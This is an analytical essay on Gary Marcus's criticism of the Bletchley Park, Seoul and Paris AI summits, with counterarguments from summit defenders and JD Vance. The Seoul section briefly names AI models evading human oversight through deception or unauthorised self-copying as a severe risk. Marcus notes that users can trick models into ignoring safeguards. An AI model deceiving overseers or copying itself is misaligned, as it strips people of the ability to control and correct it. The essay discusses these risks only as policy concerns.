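# Gary Marcus on the international AI summits, from Bletchley Park to Paris

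## The three summits and what Marcus wanted from governments

Gary Marcus is an American cognitive scientist, a professor emeritus of psychology and neural science at New York University, and one of the better-known critics of the AI industry. He doubts that large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can become reliable just by being made larger. Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real and what should we do about them* counts him among the researchers who want a return to symbolic reasoning, in which programs use explicit rules and facts. He publishes most of his commentary in a newsletter, *Marcus on AI*. On 16 May 2023 he testified on AI regulation before a US Senate subcommittee. The other witnesses were Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, and Christina Montgomery of IBM (Hendrix, 2023, *Transcript*).

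Less than six months later, governments began to hold summits on AI. The first three took place at Bletchley Park in England, in Seoul and in Paris. Marcus criticized the first summit, and he criticized the third more harshly. He had already been telling governments for some time what they should do about AI, and his criticisms are easiest to understand in light of that advice.

### Bletchley Park, 1–2 November 2023

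The British government under Rishi Sunak named the first meeting the AI Safety Summit and limited it to "frontier AI", meaning the most capable general-purpose models at the time. About 150 people from governments, companies, universities and civil society attended, according to the UK government's *Chair’s Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023). Meyer (2023) reported in *The Bletchley Declaration is no game changer* that some civil society groups complained that the organisers had shut them out.

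Twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, and the European Union agreed a non-binding statement, published by the UK government as *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023). They warned of "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable models, whether deliberate or not, and singled out cybersecurity and biotechnology. They also listed fairness, bias, privacy and human rights as matters needing attention. But their programme of joint work was to gather shared scientific evidence about frontier risk and build policies in each country to address it, and no government promised a law, a licence or an agency.

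The more tangible results came alongside the declaration. Britain launched an AI safety institute, a government body that tests models and studies their risks, and the United States announced its own. The British government also commissioned Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award-winning computer scientist, to lead a "State of the Science" report on frontier AI. On the second day, ten countries, the EU and a group of companies including OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and Meta backed a plan for governments to help test new models before release. The plan depended on the companies' consent, and the UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023) does not name China among the governments that backed it.

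The chair's summary also lists bolder ideas that the participants left for later summits. One was to give the companies' voluntary promises a legal basis. Another was to presume models dangerous until proven safe, with "gates" to pass before deployment. Marcus had asked for something close to this in the spring. Many participants also wanted governments to tackle the harms of existing AI as urgently as those of frontier AI.

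### Seoul, 21–22 May 2024

South Korea and Britain, which hosted the second meeting, dropped the word "safety" from the title and called it the AI Seoul Summit. The Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, described it as a "mini summit" in *The AI Seoul Summit* (2024). National leaders met by video on the first day and ministers met in person on the second. Ten countries and the EU signed the leaders' text, which appears in the Australian government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024). They described safety, innovation and inclusivity as "interrelated goals" and said they intended to develop an international network for the science of AI safety. By then, Japan, South Korea and Canada had also announced safety institutes.

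Seoul was partly a dilution, but ministers from 27 countries and the EU described severe risk more precisely there than the Bletchley Declaration had. They named two capabilities to watch for: meaningful help to non-state groups seeking chemical or biological weapons, and the evasion of human oversight, for instance by deception or by a model copying itself without permission. They planned to work out the thresholds at which such risks become severe and to have proposals ready for discussion before the next summit, in France. Chinese representatives took part in the talks, according to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*, but China is not on the list of signatories.

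The companies made their own promises in the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Sixteen signed, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, xAI and the Chinese firm Zhipu.ai. Four more joined later, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024). Each company promised to publish a safety framework for severe risks by the French summit. AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) reproduces the full text.

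- The company assesses the risks of a model before deploying it and, "as appropriate", before and during training. It takes into account foreseeable misuse and, where appropriate, the results of outside evaluations.
- It sets thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable unless something reduces it, explains how it chose them, and gives examples.
- It states how it will keep risks below the thresholds, including how it will protect unreleased model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft.
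- It lays down in advance what it will do if a model reaches a threshold. In the extreme case, where no safeguard is enough, it will not develop or deploy the model at all.

The companies also promised to assign responsibility for all this internally and to report on it publicly, except where disclosure would increase risk or reveal commercial secrets to a degree disproportionate to the public benefit.

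The promise not to build or release a model is strong on paper, but it is weakened by the fact that the companies apply it themselves. They set the thresholds, with input from their home governments "as appropriate", and judge whether a model has crossed them. The text contains no penalty and gives no outside body the power to overrule them. Bengio welcomed the commitments in the UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East*, but added that other regulatory measures would obviously have to accompany them.

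### Paris, 10–11 February 2025

France called the third meeting the AI Action Summit and co-chaired it with India. More than 1,000 people from over 100 countries took part, including several dozen heads of state, according to CSIS's *France’s AI Action Summit*. The French Foreign Ministry's *AI Action Summit* (2025) lists five themes: public service AI, the future of work, innovation and culture, trust in AI, and global governance. The organisers put safety under "Trust in AI" instead of giving it its own theme. That theme aimed to build trust on a scientific consensus about safety and security, according to *France Hosts Third International AI Summit* by the law firm Akin.

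The main text was a non-binding statement on "inclusive and sustainable" AI. The copy published by the Prime Minister of Canada (2025) lists 60 signatories: 58 states (including China and India), the EU and the African Union Commission. CSIS counted 61. The difference may be due to timing, since the French presidency had said more countries could still sign, as Business Recorder's *US, Britain have not signed Paris AI summit declaration* (2025) reported on the day. The United States and Britain, which hosted the first summit, did not sign, for different reasons.

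The signatories set six priorities, from wider access to AI to environmental sustainability. "Safe" appears in one of them, as the fifth of seven adjectives. Their practical measures were a platform and incubator for public-interest AI, an observatory of AI's energy use with the International Energy Agency, and a network of observatories to track AI's effects on jobs. One short paragraph deals with safety. In it, the signatories praised Bletchley and Seoul, took note of the voluntary commitments made there, and undertook to keep addressing AI's risks to "information integrity". CSIS therefore overstated slightly when it judged that safety seemed to have disappeared from the official documents. But the signatories wrote nothing about frontier models, catastrophic harm, or the thresholds that the Seoul ministers had wanted to discuss in France.

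The summit was also about investment. President Emmanuel Macron announced that French and foreign private investors would put €109 billion into AI in France over the coming years. Part of the total came from a deal with the United Arab Emirates, according to Daily Sabah's *Macron unveils ambitious $112 billion AI investment plan for France* (2025). In a speech at the close of the first day, *Déclaration de M. Emmanuel Macron, président de la République, sur l'intelligence artificielle* (2025), Macron advertised France's spare nuclear electricity to data centre builders with the line "plug, baby, plug". He told his audience to choose Europe and France for AI, and added that "this is exactly what this summit is about". He left regulation and the protection of the public interest for the next day's session with heads of government.

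The agendas show the change about as clearly as the names do. The British government set five objectives for Bletchley, all of which mention safety or risk. In Seoul safety was one of three goals, and in Paris it was part of one theme out of five. Days after the Paris summit, the British institute changed its name to the AI Security Institute. Work on safety continued around the summit, though the leaders mostly talked about other things. Bengio's group published the first full International AI Safety Report a week before the summit opened, and CSIS found that the side events included lively discussion of losing control of advanced AI.

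### What Marcus had asked for

Marcus's oldest proposal dates from 2017, when he called in the *New York Times* for a "CERN for AI", named after the European physics laboratory that many states fund together. At the time he had AI for medicine in mind. In a post shortly before Bletchley, he restated his argument that some problems are too complex for any single laboratory and not profitable enough to interest companies such as Google and Meta. By 2023 he was applying the same argument to safety. He wrote that every large company was making some effort, but that their combined efforts had not yielded much.

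In April 2023 Marcus and Anka Reuel, an AI researcher, also called for an institution to govern AI. *The world needs an international agency for artificial intelligence*, their article for *The Economist*, cited cybercrime, misinformation and the design of new toxins, as well as a more speculative long-term danger to humanity. They wanted the agency to be global, neutral and non-profit, and to look for technical solutions as well as rules, but they left its powers fairly open. Wright (2023), in *The world’s very big AI test*, noted at the time that one possible model was the International Atomic Energy Agency and a softer one was the International Civil Aviation Organization.

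The idea found an unexpected supporter. Altman told Marcus just before the Senate hearing that he favoured an international agency; Marcus replied that he should tell the senators, and Altman did. A few weeks later Sunak called for both a CERN for AI and something like the atomic energy agency. Around then Marcus, in *AI isn’t over yet nor yet in the right place*, the slides for a talk at the International Monetary Fund, put his advice into five points:

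- each country should have its own agency for AI;
- there should be an international agency, and a voluntary one would be a good start, though "maybe not enough in long run";
- AI should go through a preapproval process before widespread deployment, like the one that the US Food and Drug Administration runs for medicines;
- auditing should continue after deployment, with government backing;
- scientists must be involved.

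In *Two models of AI oversight*, a newsletter post from the same weeks, Marcus wrote that the approval process should require evidence that a system's benefits outweigh its risks. He also wanted compulsory audits by independent outsiders, strong liability laws, labels on machine-generated content, and a rule that developers may use copyrighted material only if its owners have opted in. Almost all of this needs legislation, which none of the three summits had the power to pass. A summit could, however, found the international body or commit governments to pass the laws at home.

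His main worry in that post was regulatory capture, in which an industry shapes the rules that are supposed to restrain it. He described it as governments making rules that "entrench the incumbents" and do too little for humanity. Even strict rules can do this, because large companies can afford an approval process more easily than small ones. Some critics therefore suspected that Altman was asking for regulation to keep competitors out. Marcus, who had sat three feet from him, thought him at least partly sincere but considered his sincerity irrelevant, noting that Microsoft could race ahead with OpenAI's technology whatever Altman felt.

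The kind of approval process Marcus wanted is open to this danger, and his safeguard was to have independent scientists, ethicists and civil society representatives help write the rules alongside companies. He and Reuel had counted on companies' guidance and support for the international agency. About five months before Bletchley, he argued that pictures of politicians with the executives they meant to regulate, and nobody independent in the room, sent "entirely the wrong message". "We don't need more photo opportunities," he wrote, "we need regulation – with teeth."

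### Current AI risk and AGI risk

Marcus also had a view about which dangers governments should work on. His March 2023 essay *AI risk ≠ AGI risk* distinguished two risks that people often confuse. AGI risk is the danger from future machines with general or superhuman intelligence, which might escape human control. Current AI risk is the danger from the unreliable systems that people already use. On whether AI will kill everyone, he wrote, "I don't know, and you don't either." But a system does not have to be superintelligent to cause serious trouble, and he wanted much more thought about what criminals and terrorists might do with language models.

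Marcus did not dismiss the long-term danger, which sets him apart from critics who regard talk of superintelligence as a distraction. He saw control as the problem common to present and future systems. Nobody knows when self-improving machines will arrive, he argued, but developers had little control over the systems of 2023 either, and users were already connecting them to other software that could act in the world. In the post before Bletchley he listed what developers could not guarantee: that a language model would stick to the facts, that users could not trick it into ignoring its safeguards, or that it would foresee the harm in an action it recommended. If they could not guarantee the last of these, he asked, how could anyone believe that AI safety was even on track? By this argument, work on present failures also helps prepare for later ones.

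He also cited a more immediate example, the faked recordings that circulated before the Slovak election in autumn 2023. He granted that their effect was unclear, but more than 60 elections were due around the world in 2024. So he asked governments to "balance the portfolio of risks" and fund work on both kinds.

Marcus also had a political reason. The IMF slides end with two imagined futures, and the bleak one begins in 2023 with the "AI safety" and "AI ethics" camps unable to agree on which risks to address or how to address them. Congress then gives up in disgust.

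## What Marcus said about Bletchley Park, Seoul and Paris

Marcus judged the summits from outside, using agendas, a leaked draft and other people's accounts. Two weeks before Bletchley Park he had no invitation, according to a *Daily Telegraph* profile that Browne (2023) quotes in *Nice One Cyril*, and he followed Paris from a distance. His writing on the summits consists of one essay and three short posts.

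### Before Bletchley

In the essay, from late October 2023, Marcus renewed his call for a CERN for AI and was mostly friendly to what the British government was attempting. A few days earlier, Bengio, the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton, the psychologist Daniel Kahneman and others had called for safety reviews before release, audits, licensing, international governance and substantial funding for safety research. Marcus noted that he and Altman had asked the Senate for much the same in May, and found it "heartening" that the ideas were catching on. He dismissed people who denied that AI carried any risk, naming the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen. "Don't listen to them; enormous money is at stake," he wrote. He granted that the harm so far could be called modest, but thought it better to address foreseeable risks early than to deal with the damage afterwards.

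He objected that the summit "appears to be focusing primarily on long-term AI risk". He called such risk a legitimate worry, but it was not his main one. In an interview that the Taipei Times (2023) ran in June, he had said that he was not very concerned about extinction, "at least for now", because nobody had described a concrete way it might happen. He was more troubled that developers were building systems they could not control well.

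The objection applies only partly to the summit. The dangers in cybersecurity and biotechnology that governments singled out at Bletchley include criminals and terrorists using a capable model, and Marcus had asked in March for more thought about those people. His objection was stronger on the everyday failures of systems already in use, which governments mentioned in the declaration but left out of their joint work.

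Nor did he want governments to do less about catastrophic risk. On 30 October a group led by Tolga Bilge, a forecaster and mathematics student, released an open letter asking for an international AI safety treaty and for a working group at Bletchley to start drafting it. The signatories, according to PR Newswire's *Top AI and Policy Experts Call for an International AI Safety Treaty* (2023), included Marcus, Bengio, the Chinese AI governance expert Yi Zeng and Max Tegmark, a physicist who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk. They wanted three main things from the treaty:

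- a worldwide limit on the computing power that anyone may use to train a single model, which governments would lower over time as better algorithms got more out of the same hardware (a detail from the summary posted as *Urging an International AI Treaty*);
- a CERN for AI safety, to pool money and expertise;
- a commission to monitor compliance, on the model of the International Atomic Energy Agency.

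"No letter is perfect," Marcus commented, but he loved that this one called for "concrete action". Bletchley produced no such working group.

### The open letter to Sunak

Marcus wrote his only post on the summit itself just after governments had agreed the declaration. The first line introduces his remarks on the text, but these were in an embedded item outside the body of the post. No written version has turned up, so his view of the declaration's wording is unknown. The rest of the post is about a different open letter, addressed to Sunak, which had got lost in Marcus's email and which he had now signed. He called it "very important, perhaps historic" and a landmark.

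Three British organisations had coordinated this letter and released it two days before the summit. They were the Trades Union Congress (TUC), which brings together 48 unions; Connected by Data, which campaigns for communities to have a say over data and AI; and the digital rights campaigners Open Rights Group. More than 100 organisations, experts and campaigners signed it, according to *AI Summit is dominated by Big Tech and a “missed opportunity”* (Cantwell-Corn, 2023). They included Amnesty International, Liberty, Privacy International, Consumers International, Mozilla, the AI Now Institute, and the American union federation AFL-CIO and its European counterpart.

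The signatories objected to who attended the summit and what was on the agenda, and they blamed the companies for both. In the full text, which the TUC published, they called the summit a "closed door event" that was "overly focused on speculation" about the remote existential risks of frontier systems. The corporations that build those systems, they wrote, "now seek to shape the rules". They said algorithms were already getting people fired and marking them down for loans because of their identity or postcode, the police were using discredited methods of predicting crime, and a handful of companies were squeezing out artists and small businesses. The signatories wanted the people most exposed to such harms to have an "equal seat at the table".

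The signatories did not ask for a law, a licence or an agency. Marcus signed although he had been asking for all three since the spring. He shared the complaint, but the proposed remedy was much weaker than his own.

The charge that big tech dominated the summit comes from the press release's headline. The letter is a little milder, calling civil society's involvement "selective and limited". Abby Burke of Open Rights Group went further in the group's *Letter to Rishi Sunak*, saying that the government had let businesses that profit from AI set the country's agenda. None of these critics pointed to a case in which a company had changed the agenda or the draft declaration. They inferred influence from the guest list and the choice of subject. That is reasonable up to a point, but some civil society groups did attend, and governments declared at Bletchley, as Meyer observed, that civil society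 must play a part in AI safety. The second day's testing plan supports the charge better, because it depended on the companies' consent.

Marcus concluded that "we can't let big tech call all the shots". He had raised the same worry about regulatory capture in the spring, and now he was trusting unions and campaigners to do something about it.

The two letters he signed that week are in tension. Bilge's group wanted an international treaty to deal with catastrophic risk, while the signatories of the letter to Sunak regarded much of the talk about such risk as speculation. Marcus did not explain how he reconciled them. His view that governments should "balance the portfolio" would let him sign both, since a person can want a treaty on frontier models and still think that a summit devoted to them neglects everyone else. The letter to Sunak also said that dealing with present harms would "lay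 the foundations for managing future risks", which is close to his own thinking. But he cannot have agreed with the whole letter, because only days earlier he had called the long-term worries legitimate.

### Seoul, and *Taming Silicon Valley*

Marcus seems to have published nothing about the Seoul summit. Rubin's *AI Reading List* includes three of Marcus's posts from the nine days after the summit opened, and none of them is about it, but the list is selective.

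Marcus did write about company promises in *What should we learn from OpenAI's mistakes and broken promises?*, a post that appears to date from the same month. It reviews the record of OpenAI, one of the sixteen companies that signed the Seoul commitments. OpenAI had promised to devote 20% of its efforts to safety and, according to a report in *Fortune*, had never delivered. Altman had said in 2016 that outsiders would help govern the company, but they did not. Five employees who worked on safety had recently left. Marcus concluded that the public should take whatever OpenAI said "with a grain of salt".

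He also criticised governments. The US Secretary of Homeland Security had personally courted Altman for a new AI safety board, although most of the facts on Marcus's list were already public. He thought most governments lacked the expertise to judge the companies, and that lobbying was pervasive even where intentions were good. "Regulatory capture is the default," he wrote, crediting the artist Karla Ortiz with the point, and without independent scientists who had a real voice, "we are lost". These criticisms apply to any scheme that relies on companies to keep their word. But he did not mention Seoul, and his evidence concerned only one of the sixteen companies, so the post is not an assessment of the Frontier AI Safety Commitments.

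By September 2024, Marcus had explained more fully why governments behave this way, in his book *Taming Silicon Valley*. In an excerpt, *How Elon Musk, Sam Altman, and the Silicon Valley elite manipulate the public*, Marcus (2024) described two stories that he thought the industry used on politicians. One was that China would get to the next big model first, and the other was that AI was so powerful that it was about to kill everyone. He wrote that companies had persuaded many of the world's major governments to take the second story seriously. That story, he said, made their products sound cleverer than they were, drove up share prices, and drew attention away from misinformation and fraud with cloned voices. The companies had no good answer to these problems and were happy to let the public bear the harms.

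Marcus told Hendrix (2024), in *Gary Marcus Wants to Tame Silicon Valley*, that money was only half the explanation, and that the other half was that the companies did not know how to fix the problems they already had. His example was hiring software that probably discriminates, in a country where no law lets outsiders audit it. He said it is "a fig leaf, not a solution" when a company worth a trillion dollars or more gives a million to fight disinformation.

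This argument is harsher than the one he made before Bletchley, when he said that the agenda was lopsided. He now said that companies had an interest in making it lopsided and had largely succeeded. He does not name Bletchley in the excerpt, but his account would explain the agenda he had criticised there.

The theory is weak on motive, though. His evidence is that dozens of technology leaders signed a statement in May 2023 that AI might cause extinction, and that none of them then appeared to slow down. But a company that sincerely fears the technology may still keep going if it expects its rivals to carry on without it. Marcus partly conceded this in the interview, saying he did not know what Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, really believed and was giving his impression. The theory also doesn't easily explain Bengio and Hinton, who took the long-term danger very seriously without a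 company to promote, and whose proposals Marcus had welcomed. If rivalry keeps the companies going, the case for rules that bind all of them is as strong as he thought, whatever anyone's motives.

### Paris: why he opposed signing

Marcus published his first post on Paris, *Paris AI Summit Train Wreck*, during the summit. "I am not there," he wrote, but from what he could tell the meeting had gone so badly that it displeased almost everyone, "for different, and somewhat conflicting reasons". He thought Macron was perhaps the only person grinning. People had started complaining before the summit opened, when a draft of the planned statement leaked. Tegmark was irate, and at least two major countries looked unlikely to sign.

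Marcus tended to agree with those who wanted governments to refuse. He wrote that the draft "would accomplish little" and would "let too many people off the hook", because they could say they had addressed AI's risks when they had done little.

Marcus argues that the statement was harmful as well as weak, whereas a government might sign a weak text on the grounds that it does no harm. A leader who signs can tell voters that the problem is in hand, which reduces the pressure to pass a law. When the text commits nobody to anything on the main risks, that reassurance may be its most important effect. On this view, a summit that ends without an agreement is better than one that ends with an empty agreement, because everyone can at least see that the work remains to be done.

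Marcus gave no example of a government using a summit text as cover in this way, and did not say how refusing to sign would lead to a better text next time. He also had to distinguish the draft from other modest steps, because in 2023 he had told the IMF that even a voluntary international agency would be a good start. The obvious difference is that an agency has staff and a task and can grow, which a statement can't do unless it sets one up. The signatories of the final Paris statement did set up bodies, but these were for public-interest AI, energy use and jobs, so his complaint about risk mostly stands.

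The Bletchley Declaration was no more binding, so the same reasoning might count against it, though it did name catastrophic harm and commit governments to studying it. Marcus may have said whether he thought that was enough to justify signing, but his remarks are missing.

The rest of the post gives little detail. Marcus wrote that "Regulatory capture seemed huge" and left the details to other people's social media posts. He called the summit a "wasted opportunity" given the big names it had assembled, and hoped for better luck next time.

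### Paris: the answer to Vance

The second post, *Everything I warned about in Taming Silicon Valley*, is angrier and has a different target. JD Vance, the US vice president, had warned the summit that day against "excessive regulation" of AI. Marcus thought Vance was implying that any regulation would be excessive, as the big companies might have hoped.

Marcus called Vance's warning about excessive regulation "sophistry", because excessive regulation is by definition too much in any field and nobody can disagree with a warning against it. He argued that the question was whether the United States had too much AI regulation, and that Vance had no evidence "whatsoever" that it did. Arguably, Marcus wrote, it had almost none, and the White House had rescinded the previous administration's executive order on AI only three weeks earlier. Based on Vance's warning, he predicted that the new administration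 would do everything in its power to protect businesses "and nothing to protect individuals".

Marcus's reply is hard to fault as a point about American law. But he does not consider that Vance, who was speaking in Europe, may have been objecting to the EU's existing AI law or to rules that no one had passed yet.

He thought the speech had "pretty much confirmed" his book, and he restated its premise:

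- the leaders of the technology industry were taking over the world;
- they were passing off language models as artificial general intelligence, although the models still made things up and committed silly errors;
- governments believed too much of this, were too close to the companies and would follow their lead;
- there would be little or no regulation, despite massive risks from cybercrime, misinformation, bias and reliance on inadequate systems, for instance by the military;
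- the only hope left to citizens would be to protest, or even to boycott generative AI.

A vice president's speech is decent evidence that one government intended to regulate very little, but weaker evidence of why. Both a government under the companies' influence and one that simply disliked regulation would give such a speech, and Marcus offered nothing to tell them apart. The speech also had no bearing on how good language models were. His political argument does not really depend on the models being weak, however, because there would be more reason to regulate them if they were as powerful as the companies claimed.

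In 2023 Marcus was telling senators which agencies to create. By the Paris summit he was placing his hopes in the public instead, and he wrote that AI would not work for people unless they spoke up "very, very loudly".

On China, Marcus partly agreed with Vance, who had warned of authoritarian uses of AI. He thought the warning was "absolutely right" but wondered where the administration's own conduct would lead, since it had given a private citizen with an interest in AI almost unlimited access to Treasury records. He also pointed out that building large American models would not stop China from using its own for repression.

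In the first post Marcus wanted governments to refuse the draft, and in the second he attacked the United States, which did refuse, though he never said that it should have signed. His objection was different from Washington's. He opposed the draft because of what it left out, whereas the United States, he reported, had "apparently" told the organisers that it would not sign anything that mentioned environmental costs or existential risks from AI. Marcus saw this as further proof that the administration would leave citizens to bear whatever damage AI did to the world.

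If the report was accurate, it may also help to explain the text he disliked. Organisers who hoped for an American signature had a reason to keep existential risk out of the statement, though they kept environmental sustainability in and the United States still did not sign. This is speculation, and Marcus did not suggest it, but if it is right, one of the governments he criticised for following the companies helped to produce the empty statement he complained about.

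Neither post mentions the investment pledges, which Macron most wanted to talk about. Marcus's complaint in Paris was about governments that follow the companies, and it would be a guess to extend it to governments that seek their money. He came closest in the book excerpt, five months before the summit, when he wrote that the mere idea that AI companies might make a fortune gave them immense power, because governments dare not tread on "a potential cash cow".

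## The case for the summits, and the case for putting opportunity first

Marcus opposed signing the Paris draft because he thought a weak text could do harm. Ciaran Martin, a former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, thought the Bletchley texts were weak too, but he defended the summit that produced them. He attended its first day and wrote about it in *Optimists, doomers and securo-pragmatists*, an essay for Oxford's Blavatnik School of Government.

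### A modest start

Martin conceded to the critics that the declaration and the testing plan were "relatively thin on detail", that worries about the dominance of great powers and very rich companies were legitimate, and that Sunak had been silly to interview Elon Musk in public. But Martin thought the critics were comparing the summit with a better one that nobody had offered to hold. Britain had not competed to host the event, as cities do for the Olympics, and without Sunak's invitation "the alternative was nothing at all", Martin said in the University of Oxford's *Oxford AI experts comment on the outcomes*.

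He was thinking of the early internet, which its designers built without security in mind. Nobody held a meeting like Bletchley about it, and people still suffer cyberattacks as a result. He also thought a series of summits would be useful in itself, because bureaucracies (he included big technology companies) work to deadlines and now had to prepare for meetings in Korea and France.

"Nothing at all" is a slight exaggeration. The G7, the OECD and the United Nations were already working on AI, and Keegan McBride, another Oxford academic, thought the G7's work and an American executive order had undercut the summit. But the summit included China, which is not in the G7. Martin argued that rules would not be truly global without Beijing's signature, and that excluding China would not slow its AI development. John Tasioulas, an Oxford philosopher who suspected the declaration's value was largely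 symbolic, still called China's inclusion perhaps the summit's biggest achievement.

Matt Clifford, a technology investor who had represented Sunak in the preparations, gave MPs a similar account the following week, recorded in the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Governance of artificial intelligence (AI)* (2023). He said that Britain "obviously had to keep the declaration relatively high-level", but that it was the first shared statement on what frontier AI is and what risks it carries, and that both China and the United States had signed it. At the summit, the American commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo, and a Chinese vice minister, Wu Zhaohui, had spoken from the same stage and called for cooperation, according to *Rival powers agree that AI poses new risks* (2023).

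This approach had limits. Britain won China's agreement to the declaration, which demanded little, but the organisers never meant to include China in the more concrete and demanding testing plan. Clifford said there had been no quarrel. He explained that Chinese and Western AI companies served separate markets, and that such "quite intrusive" testing called for governments with shared values and a history of security cooperation. He thought China was unlikely ever to come under the same testing regime, although the two sides' standards might converge.

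Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who directs a research programme on AI at Cambridge, called the declaration "an important step forward" in *Comment on the Bletchley Declaration* (2023). He thought governments were right to agree that future frontier systems could cause catastrophic harm, to place a "particularly strong responsibility" on the developers, and to ask them to be open about how they would monitor dangerous capabilities. He also welcomed the passages on human rights, bias and privacy, and found it heartening that countries as different as Kenya, the United States and China could agree on so much.

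Ó hÉigeartaigh's praise came with conditions. Six leading companies had published safety policies the week before, and his group found that they lacked key details. He wanted academics, civil society and governments to oversee such policies. He also warned that methods for testing models were immature, and that work on frontier risks must not detract from work on the harms that existing systems do to vulnerable people. He wrote that the real test would be whether governments cooperated on concrete steps, and he hoped they would agree in South Korea on international standards and monitoring. Marcus could have accepted nearly all of this, but unlike him, Ó hÉigeartaigh was willing to welcome a text requesting openness from companies before anyone had the power to require it.

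### Why frontier AI came first

Clifford's defence of the agenda was mostly about timing. OpenAI had finished GPT-4 in the summer of 2022, at a rumoured cost of $60 million, and he expected companies to release models in 2024 that had cost 10 to 100 times as much. More investment generally meant more capability, but even the developers could not predict what a new model would be able to do, and by default a very broad range of people would have access to it. Governments therefore had only a few months to prepare.

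He also argued that companies could not test for the worst dangers by themselves, because they did not know enough about the most extreme cyber and biological threats and competition would push them to hurry. OpenAI had spent six months testing GPT-4 when it had no significant rival in chatbots, and Clifford expected heavy commercial pressure to release its next model early.

This is a stronger case for the agenda than one based on extinction, and it partly answers Marcus, who thought the summit was mainly about long-term risk. Clifford rejected the division between long-term and short-term risks because 2024 was not far away. He counted bias, misinformation and election interference as safety problems, and said the summit had included sessions on the risks of integrating AI into society.

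He had a weaker answer for the unions and campaigners whose letter Marcus signed. They were concerned with systems that employers, lenders and the police already used, most of which were much less advanced than frontier models. Britain's AI minister told City A.M. (*‘Doom mongering’ Bletchley Declaration slammed by tech experts for lack of scope*) that the summit was purely about frontier models, and that he would "absolutely hate" to see the big laboratories capture regulation. But Brent Mittelstadt of the Oxford Internet Institute pointed out in the University of Oxford collection that researchers had spent a decade developing remedies for present harms. He thought governments could have started applying those instead of calling for more research.

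Martin did not really defend the agenda either. He called himself a "securo-pragmatist", someone who thinks AI creates many separate problems, from disinformation to easier access to biological weapons, and that each needs its own solution. He recalled that governments had once focused more on preventing a "Cyber 9/11" than on the ordinary software flaws behind everyday data theft and disruption. He feared a similar mistake with AI, and he listed regulatory capture among the main challenges ahead. On both points he is close to Marcus. They disagree about the effect of a weak agreement, since Martin thought Bletchley had "certainly" done no harm.

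### Tegmark's change of mood, and the defence of Paris

Max Tegmark had asked for a treaty before Bletchley and did not get one, but he later described the summit as an achievement. Knott's *Paris AI Summit summary* quotes his complaint that the Paris statement "completely ignores the scientific and political consensus" on risks from smarter-than-human AI that governments had agreed at Bletchley. That is a generous reading of the Bletchley Declaration, which discusses frontier models and problems of control, but it explains his anger, because he had expected later summits to build on the first.

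Tegmark's Future of Life Institute urged countries not to sign the Paris statement, according to CSIS. Tegmark told a columnist in the Deccan Herald that governments should at least have addressed the security concerns in the International AI Safety Report. In a statement to Euronews (2025), he called "appeasing words that lack substance" a step backwards for international cooperation. Marcus had reached much the same verdict. But Tegmark's view of Bletchley implies that a non-binding text can be worth having if governments use it to name the danger. Marcus never said whether he agreed with that.

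Some people also thought Paris was worthwhile. Tasioulas, Cofone and Green, in *Paris AI Summit misses opportunity for global AI governance*, were disappointed overall but welcomed the statement's turn from existential threats towards human rights, sustainability and work. In 2023 Marcus had asked for more attention to present harms, so one might have expected him to like this part, but governments promised little on these subjects beyond observatories to study them.

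Mike Bracken of the consultancy Public Digital had a better argument for Paris. He told Computer Weekly's *AI Action Summit* that the meetings that matter are those that result in "institutions, money, change and delivery", so he thought the statement mattered far less than Current AI, a new public-private partnership to support AI for the public good. Marcus might have agreed about institutions in general, but Current AI was designed to fund useful AI and was not given the job of controlling dangerous AI.

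### Vance's case for opportunity

JD Vance told the Paris audience that his subject was "AI opportunity" and that safety had been the theme of an earlier summit. He did not want better safety summits. Roll Call's *JD Vance Addresses the AI Action Summit in Paris* (2025) has the full transcript.

His main argument was that excessive regulation "could kill a transformative industry just as it's taking off". He compared AI to the steam engine and Bessemer steel, and said a new industrial revolution would never happen if overregulation stopped innovators from taking risks. He attributed America's lead to its open regulatory environment. He expected the world to spend roughly $700 billion on AI in 2028, with more than half going to the United States.

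Vance cited European laws as evidence of the damage. He said the EU's Digital Services Act burdened American companies with rules about taking down content, and that the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, cost small firms so much that some blocked European users. This partly answers Marcus, who had judged the speech by American law. But neither European law is mainly about AI, and Vance did not mention the EU's AI Act, which is. He also gave no example of a safety rule that had held back an AI model.

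*Vice President JD Vance Resets the Global AI Agenda*, from the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, praised the speech as a rejection of the "precautionary principle" in favour of "permissionless innovation". The precautionary principle requires developers to show that a technology is safe before they release it, while permissionless innovation lets them release it unless someone shows that it does harm. Marcus's preapproval process would put the burden of proof on the developer. The disagreement over who bears that burden is deeper than the one over whether existing regulation is "excessive".

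Vance said that the people demanding the most aggressive regulation were very often those who already had an advantage in the market. When a "massive incumbent" asks for safety rules, he said, politicians should ask whether the rules would benefit the public or the incumbent. Marcus had the same worry, but he wanted independent scientists to help write the rules, whereas Vance wanted fewer of them.

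The argument also fitted 2023 better than 2025. Sam Altman had asked the Senate for regulation in 2023, but in Paris he said that Europeans "don't have to regulate more" (Adamson and Madhani, 2025, *JD Vance says AI is ‘on par with the invention of the steam engine’*). Miles Brundage, who had left OpenAI partly so that people would take his policy views more seriously, shared some of Vance's worry about regulatory capture, but pointed out in *Emergency blog post* that people outside big technology companies were also warning of serious risks. Company executives kept warning of catastrophe too, although they had little to gain from it under the new administration. If Vance was serious about fair competition, enforcing competition law was also a more direct remedy. Tasioulas and colleagues noted that he had once called for the break-up of Google, but doubted that the administration would enforce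 the law strictly enough to match his words.

Vance said that power stations and chip factories, not "hand-wringing about safety", would win the AI future. Near the end of his speech he added that this did not mean "that all concerns about safety go out the window, but focus matters". Brundage thought this remark was in some respects a stronger acknowledgement of the problem than anything in the leaked Paris draft. Vance also promised to protect American AI and chips from theft and misuse, but he did not say which safety concerns he took seriously or what he would do about them.

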